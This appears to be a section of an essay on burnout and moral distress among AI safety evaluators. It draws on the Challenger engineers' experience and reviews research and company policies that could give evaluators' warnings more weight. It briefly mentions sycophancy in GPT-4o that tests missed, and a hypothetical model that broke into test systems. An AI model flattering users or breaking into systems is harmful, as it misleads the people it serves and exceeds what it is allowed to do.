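Normalisation could also explain softer safety reports. An evaluator who has seen five models released with the same weakness, without disaster, may come to regard it as acceptable. She would write a milder report about the sixth because she was less worried, without feeling futile, tired or cynical. The weakness might be harmless, and the milder report would then be an improvement.

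A company could try to tell these cases apart by asking evaluators anonymously how dangerous they think a model is and comparing the answers with their signed reports. If evaluators expressed more concern anonymously than in their reports, that would suggest they were keeping quiet. If they expressed little concern in both, either they had got used to the danger or they were right that there was little. An outside tester seeing the model for the first time might help show which.

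### What happened to the engineers

Some of the engineers became whistleblowers after the accident by giving information about their employer to outsiders who could act on it. Allan McDonald, their supervisor, was at the back of a closed hearing when Mulloy said that everyone had agreed the temperature was no problem. McDonald defended the engineers and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against a launch below 53°F. Boisjoly testified and handed over documents. He and Ebeling also described the telephone conference to National Public Radio reporters, who kept their names secret at the time.

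Colleagues and managers shunned Boisjoly, and Thiokol took him off space work. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes an obituary that says he had headaches, double vision and depression, and skipped church to avoid people. "It destroyed my career, my life, everything else," he told the Associated Press in 1988, in an interview quoted by Whistleblowing Today. He went on long-term disability leave with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012), he then spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on engineering ethics.

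He had been overruled, but he had also watched seven people die as he had feared they would, and his employer had then made his working life miserable, so his illness should not be treated as a case of burnout from futility. The remark about his career is mainly about how his employer treated him. He seems to have felt little guilt. In 1987 he said he could have done nothing more, because he had been talking to the people who had the power to stop the launch.

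Ebeling had made the same argument to the same people but felt differently. Three weeks after the accident he said he should have done more, and his guilt lasted 30 years.

Accounts differ on what happened to McDonald's career. The Los Angeles Times obituary of Boisjoly says that McDonald's disclosure destroyed it. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol demoted him, but that members of Congress threatened to cut the company off from NASA contracts if it punished the engineers. Thiokol then put him in charge of redesigning the joints, which he called "the best therapy in the world". Michigan Public's account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and draws on an interview with McDonald.

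McDonald's recovery fits the idea that having influence relieves this kind of strain, but he also got his position back, and the redesign worked. One man's explanation of his own recovery isn't enough to separate the effects of these three things.

These engineers are famous because a disaster proved them right, so their health is weak evidence about whistleblowers in general. A fair comparison would need to include people who objected only internally and people who reported externally a danger that never materialised. The second group would resemble AI whistleblowers more closely. Congress protected McDonald after seven people died on live television, but an evaluator who discloses that a model might one day help someone build a weapon has no such event to point to and would depend much more on whatever legal protection exists.

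### Protest in numbers

Going outside the company alone is a drastic step, but staff can also protest together, as at least 1,300 did by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 letter on slowing AI development. Organisational silence at AI companies is far from complete.

A joint letter mainly reduces the fear of speaking up. A company cannot easily punish hundreds of people at once, and each signature shows other employees that they are not alone in worrying. That may matter a good deal, since in interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue thought their colleagues were also uncomfortable raising it.

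A letter does less to relieve the feeling of futility. Signing is easy, and a large company can read a general appeal, agree with much of it and launch the same model the following week. If executives do nothing, 1,300 people rather than one may conclude that speaking is useless. If executives respond, the letter could persuade staff who had given up on their own reports that they have some power.

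A letter also does not replace ordinary reporting. Its signatories call for a change across the industry, whereas an evaluator's report describes a particular flaw in a particular model. An evaluator might sign the letter and still leave an inconvenient result out of her next report. The weak correlation between voice and silence suggests that this would not be unusual. The number of signatures therefore shows that many employees are willing to protest, but not what they are leaving out of their reports.

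### Accurate work by people who have given up

Even if safety staff are burnt out and cynical, their work may still be good. Automated tests give the same score whoever starts them. Ethics staff who are content to leave the decision to others, as many of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were, can take pride in a correct report that changes nothing. Giving up might even make a tester more honest, because if she no longer expects to persuade the product team, she has no reason to soften her findings to please it.

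The general evidence points the other way, though not very precisely. Knoll and colleagues cite earlier research linking burnout to poorer job performance and suggest that silence may be part of the reason. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, found that three forms of silence were associated with task performance even after allowing for how much people spoke up. Lainidi and colleagues mention evidence that burnout is associated with declines in memory and other mental abilities, in both self-reports and objective tests.

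The objective tests are better evidence than the self-reports here, because feeling ineffective is part of burnout. When researchers ask burnt-out people how well they work or how many mistakes they make, they are partly measuring burnout twice. Records kept by others avoid this problem, but they miss mistakes that nobody notices.

Counting errors may also fail to show that an evaluator has given up. Suppose she has to run 20 standard tests before a launch and has time to try five ideas of her own. If each idea has a 4 per cent chance of exposing a serious problem that the standard tests miss, the five together have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). Once she has given up, she runs only the standard tests and loses that chance, but she reports every score correctly, so nobody checking her report would find a mistake.

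The tests that missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o also had a serious gap. A rested and optimistic team can leave the same gap, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that burnout contributed to it.

A company could check whether disillusioned evaluators still do good work by planting flaws in a test version of a model, some covered by the standard tests and some not, and seeing who finds them. If disillusionment does harm mainly by ending voluntary effort, cynical and hopeful evaluators should find about the same number of covered flaws, but the hopeful ones should find more of the rest. If the two groups did equally well on both kinds, that would cast doubt on the sixth premise, at least for the testing itself. The evaluators would also have to report what they found, and a flaw that someone noticed but never mentioned would be as useful a result as one that everybody missed.

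## What reduces the strain

An AI company that wants its evaluators to stay and keep reporting could give them less work, help them cope with decisions they think are wrong, or give their reports more influence. Researchers have tested lighter workloads and ethics discussions on hospital staff, with modest results. Hardly anyone has studied what happens to employees when their warnings gain influence, so the case for giving them more rests mostly on reasoning about what makes people feel their work is futile.

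### Hours and workload

Employers can tackle overwork by changing the job or by training people to cope with it. *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout* (Bes, Shoman and colleagues, 2023) combined 13 controlled studies of changes to the job, two of which also trained individual workers. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) combined 33 studies of doctors in specialist training. The table gives the effects on exhaustion in standard deviations, where a negative number means less exhaustion. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

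| Source | Kind of measure | Studies | Effect on exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiratipaisarl and colleagues | Coaching or meditation | 25 | −0.25 |
| Kiratipaisarl and colleagues | Changes to the job | 8 | Not significant |
| Bes and colleagues | All measures | 13 | −0.30 |
| Bes and colleagues | Staff help to redesign their work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Bes and colleagues | Changes to workload | 2 | −0.44 |
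| Bes and colleagues | Changes to the job plus individual training | 2 | −0.54 |

An effect of −0.30 would still leave the invented tester who works 70 hours a week exhausted. Her exhaustion score would fall from 4.8 to about 4.4, if testers' scores vary as much as those of the Spanish students.

The larger effects are the least certain. One of the two workload studies increased staffing by half at four clinics, and the other taught nurses a new approach to care. Only the staffing increase resembles hiring more testers before a launch, and that study covered just 69 doctors. Bes and colleagues rated the overall quality of their evidence as very low.

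Oddly, changing the job did nothing measurable for the doctors in training. Six of those eight studies altered shift lengths or rest days, which may not help if doctors have to fit the same work into different hours. The results for coaching and meditation are not very solid either. Eleven of those 25 studies compared doctors only with their own earlier scores. In three of the eleven, more than half the participants dropped out, and those who found the programme useless may have been the most likely to leave.

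Aust, Møller and colleagues (2023), in *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, summarised 52 reviews and found strong evidence that changing the job can reduce burnout. They graded the evidence by the quality of the reviews, how well they agreed and how many studies had control groups. Evidence can meet those criteria even when the effect size is uncertain, so their finding can be consistent with the "very low" rating. Reviews that compared changing the job with training individuals disagreed about which works better. Hiring more testers is a plausible remedy for exhaustion, but the evidence on keeping staff was weak, so a company has little reason to be sure that fewer people will quit.

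### Ethics discussions, debriefing and resilience training

Hospitals usually respond to moral distress by teaching staff about ethics or having them discuss hard cases. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of such efforts. Only 21 measured moral distress directly and in a way that allowed a conclusion. Of these, eight found a clear reduction, four had mixed results, eight found no change and one found an increase.

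Five of the eight reductions come from studies with no comparison group. Hospitals tend to start such programmes when distress is unusually high, so it may well have fallen without them. Two of the four randomised trials also found a reduction, so the effect could be real, but the reviewers could not establish in either trial that the assessors were unaware of who had received the programme.

A Swedish trial did not find that regular ethics discussions reduced moral distress among hospital staff. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomly assigned five hospital wards to hold a one-hour ethics discussion each month for six months and compared them with four wards that held none. On a scale from 0 to 432, average moral distress fell from 72 to 67 on the discussion wards and rose from 65 to 66 on the others, a difference small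 enough to be due to chance. Staff on the discussion wards gave better ratings for ethical climate, which covers how openly colleagues could talk about values and how far they respected one another. But only 58 people completed all three surveys, fewer than the 70 the researchers needed, and distress was low to begin with.

People often say that these conversations help even when their distress scores barely change. In *Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (Wocial, Miller and colleagues, 2023), 18 of 20 interviewees said their distress had fallen after facilitated discussions, but questionnaires from 31 participants showed no significant change. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have liked the discussions more than others did. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of services that advise staff on difficult cases, cites a survey in which 28 of 35 respondents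 said that involving the service had at least somewhat reduced their distress. The Swedish questionnaire also asks how often distressing situations occur, and a discussion group can do little to change that. A monthly meeting of evaluators could similarly improve relations within the team while the company kept releasing models they thought were dangerous.

Debriefing after a bad event has weaker support. *Caring for Caregivers*, a review of research on burn teams, mentions pilot projects in which staff were satisfied with debriefings and felt less stressed. But *What do we really know about addressing burnout among healthcare workers?* (Goetzel, Fazen and colleagues, 2026) reports that debriefings triggered by events such as a patient's death had no significant effect on burnout. A meeting held only after a troubling launch might also do little to reduce burnout among AI safety staff.

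Goetzel and colleagues found regular peer groups more promising. In one trial, 74 doctors were divided between a control group and a group that got an hour of paid time every other week to talk with colleagues. Depersonalisation was no lower in the discussion group when the meetings ended, but it was lower three and twelve months later. In a later trial with 125 doctors, the share with high depersonalisation fell by 11.4 per cent in the discussion groups and rose by 2.0 per cent on the waiting list. Such groups might also help evaluators who have become cynical. However, exhaustion did not improve in the earlier trial, and the delayed benefit could be false if the doctors who felt worst had stopped answering the surveys.

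*Futureproofing the healthcare workforce in Europe* summarises a review of 44 randomised trials of resilience training. The training made health workers more resilient and reduced depression and stress, but had no effect on anxiety or wellbeing, and the certainty of the evidence was low. Such training can help without changing the decision that caused the distress.

### Giving reports more influence

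Only one of the 32 studies that Lang-Illievich and colleagues found acted mainly on the source of moral distress. In that study, an American hospital changed its policy so that nurses could call in palliative-care specialists on their own initiative. This is a little like letting an evaluator order a second round of tests without asking the product team. The study was not among the eight that found a clear reduction in distress, but one study of one hospital can't settle whether such powers help.

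In other workplaces, Aust and colleagues found moderate evidence that workers' health can improve when they get more influence over their tasks or how their work is organised. Changes that employers made to save money were more likely to do harm. However, AI safety staff could gain more influence over their own tasks and still have no say in whether a model is released.

At least five measures could give an evaluator more influence over releases, or a clearer view of the influence she has.

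If a company agrees on a release threshold in advance, its safety staff don't have to win an argument in launch week. Executives may find it easier to accept a limit before they know which product it will delay. But a threshold covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and the company can rewrite it.

Authority to delay a launch also helps with unforeseen dangers. It could be as limited as the two-week hold given to the testers in the invented example, after which an executive decides. The evaluator gains time for more tests and a guarantee that someone senior must consider the problem.

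Requiring executives to answer every report in writing leaves the decision with them but makes the evidence harder to ignore. It also creates a record, so colleagues and the board can see when an executive has rejected five reports for lack of proof without ever saying what proof would be enough.

Letting evaluators appeal to the board gives them a hearing from people who did not set the launch date. Board members may still depend on executives for most of their information, and few employees will want to go over their manager's head more than once. The option could help even if nobody uses it, because an executive who knows the board might read a report has a reason to answer it properly.

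Telling staff later what their reports changed is probably the easiest of these measures. It would work best if the whole team heard the results. Most people in the hypothetical team of 20 saw no effect from their own reports, but if the company told everyone about the ten or so changes the team had brought about, all 20 would have evidence that reporting works. If the reports had changed nothing, honest feedback would make people more pessimistic, with good reason.

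### One report and two replies

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into 12 of 40 test systems and asks for a month's delay. An executive decides to launch on time.

In one version, she gets a reply that accepts the finding and says the company will limit the relevant functions to customers it has vetted. It explains why the executive thinks this protects people better than a month's delay would, and promises to withdraw the functions if monitoring finds more than three attacks in the first two weeks. In the other version, the reply thanks her for her valuable work and says leadership takes safety very seriously and considered all perspectives before deciding to proceed.

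How much each reply should change a staff member's mind depends on how often companies that weigh reports send such replies, compared with companies that ignore them. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts out thinking her company is equally likely to weigh her reports or ignore them, and that a company sends a specific reply 80 per cent of the time if it weighs reports and 10 per cent of the time if it ignores them.

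| What she receives | Probability that the company ignores her reports |
|---|---|
| Before any reply | 50% |
| The specific reply | 11% |
| The empty reply | 82% |

The launch goes ahead in both versions, but she ends up with opposite beliefs about whether to write another report. The empty reply could also be worse than no reply, because an executive who has to answer and still writes nothing of substance gives her much stronger evidence of indifference than one who stays silent when replies are optional. Even attentive executives often don't answer if they don't have to. If they stay silent 70 per cent of the time and indifferent ones 95 per cent, silence would raise her estimate that an executive is indifferent only from 50 to 58 per cent.

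Written refusals could backfire, since the students whom Andrieu and colleagues turned down felt more helpless than those who heard nothing. But those refusals gave no reasons, so they were similar to an empty reply. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, students worked longer when someone looked at their sheets, but nobody rejected their work. Neither experiment tested a refusal with reasons, so it is unclear whether reasons would outweigh the disappointment of being turned down.

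A specific reply is also easy to fake. If executives had a language model draft a detailed answer to every report, an indifferent company might send convincing replies 60 per cent of the time. A specific reply would then lower her estimate only from 50 to 43 per cent. The promise to withdraw the functions is harder to fake, because two weeks later she can check whether the company kept it.

Even a sincere reply to an evaluator's warning can mislead her about her influence, because the company may already have planned the restriction she recommended. She would feel that her work was less futile without having any more effect on the release, so a company should not treat happier evaluators as proof that its decisions have improved.

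### Rules and promises in 2025 and 2026

AI companies had channels for raising concerns by 2025, but these mainly dealt with broken rules. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tells employees who suspect a breach of the framework to use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and promises to track and investigate their reports. Under its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer's conduct. If a company followed every step and released a model despite an evaluator's warning, the evaluator would have no breach to report through either channel.

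California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a legal duty to answer staff warnings. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

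The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what they have done in response, and they must report the disclosures to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

However, it requires them only for serious disclosures, and an ordinary test report would not qualify. Contractors would not be covered, and someone who reviews products for fairness might not be either. A monthly update could also be as empty as the second reply above. Still, whistleblowing damaged Roger Boisjoly's health and career, so legal protection is worth having.

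SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives written thresholds some legal force. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

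An evaluator who joined Anthropic because of the pledge may feel that the company broke its word by dropping it, which would be closer to betrayal than to losing an argument. A colleague who never believed the pledge may prefer a policy that admits how the company will behave. Anthropic can still slow down without the pledge, and Zarkesh credits it with later delaying the training of its next frontier model. But evaluators can no longer point to a written promise and have to hope that executives will choose to wait.

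In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The main attraction for safety staff is a second opinion, because an executive may find it harder to dismiss a warning as one tester's pessimism if someone from another organisation has repeated the test. But employees could feel less influential if executives start to listen only to the outsiders. And if the outsiders can neither delay a launch nor publish what they find, the company can ignore their reports too.

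OpenAI has also proposed that developers should need a safety case before they continue frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would shift the burden of proof. The engineers at Morton Thiokol could not prove that the O-rings would fail, but under a similar rule their managers would have had to show that the rings would hold in the cold. If the company assigns the safety case to safety staff, however, an evaluator may have to make the best case for a model she wants to stop, which could easily add to her moral distress.

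No published study seems to have tested how any of these measures affects safety staff. SB 53 is less than a year old, the embedded evaluators are newer, and the safety-case rule is only a proposal. Companies also have little reason to publish a survey that might show their staff feel ignored.

### Support as a substitute for change

Critics argue that wellbeing programmes teach people to put up with problems their employer ought to fix. *Investigating Moral Distress in Clinical Research Professionals* makes this argument about people who help run medical trials. One interviewee, convinced that "no one's going to do anything" about a concern, began asking patients extra questions to catch anything the lead investigator might miss. The paper argues that this kind of coping adds to a person's burden and can't last. The case also shows how futility can lead to overwork, because the interviewee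 took on more work after giving up on a complaint.

Research on remedies gives some support to critics who trace burnout to working conditions. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* points out that mindfulness and similar programmes leave those conditions unchanged. It found only ten studies of organisational measures, though, and the most rigorous of those found no effect. The critics may well be right about the cause, but that doesn't mean anyone has found a workplace change that reliably fixes it.

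Support can also help with problems that no change in authority would remove. A red-teamer who spends the day getting a model to describe torture may need counselling. Pendse and colleagues recommend both individual and organisational measures, partly because institutions change slowly and people need help now. They note that OpenAI, in its own account of its external red-teaming, recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Bes and colleagues found the largest effect when individual and organisational measures were combined, but that result comes from only two studies.

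After a resilience course, an evaluator might sleep better and argue with executives more confidently, or she might decide that the next launch is not worth a fight. A stress questionnaire would show an improvement either way, so a company could wrongly conclude that the course had worked. A company that runs such a course should also check whether staff still take their doubts to senior people.

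### False alarms and delay

Giving safety staff the power to hold a launch would certainly cause some needless delays. Suppose a company makes 50 launches a year, two of them seriously dangerous. If its evaluators hold 90 per cent of the dangerous launches and 10 per cent of the safe ones, they will on average hold 1.8 dangerous launches and 4.8 safe ones. Nearly three quarters of the holds would be false alarms, even though the evaluators are good at their job.

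If each hold lasts two weeks, the company loses about 13 weeks of launch time a year, or just over seven weeks for each dangerous launch it catches. That delay is well worth it if the danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon, but not if it is an embarrassing chatbot. The delay can also reduce safety when the held version fixes a flaw in the one already in use. The power to hold launches is meant to strengthen staff warnings, but it could weaken them if executives stop taking holds seriously after a few false alarms.

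A veto could also move the conflict to a stage that is harder for outsiders to see. A product manager who can't overrule an evaluator might press for a more lenient one, argue over which tests count, or call the launch a "limited preview" so that the rule doesn't apply. The evaluator would also share the blame for any harm from a launch she let through, whereas at present she can tell herself that the chief executive made the decision. She might feel less futile but more afraid, and might block almost every launch to protect herself.

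These problems are stronger objections to a permanent veto than to a short hold that an executive can end by giving written reasons. A short hold limits the harm from a false alarm and leaves final responsibility with the executive. The company could also restrict holds to severe dangers and review past ones to see how many were justified. If OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal test results, then evaluators' tests can stop a launch without a veto. But that depended on executives being willing to act on the results, and a hold would matter most at a company where they are not.
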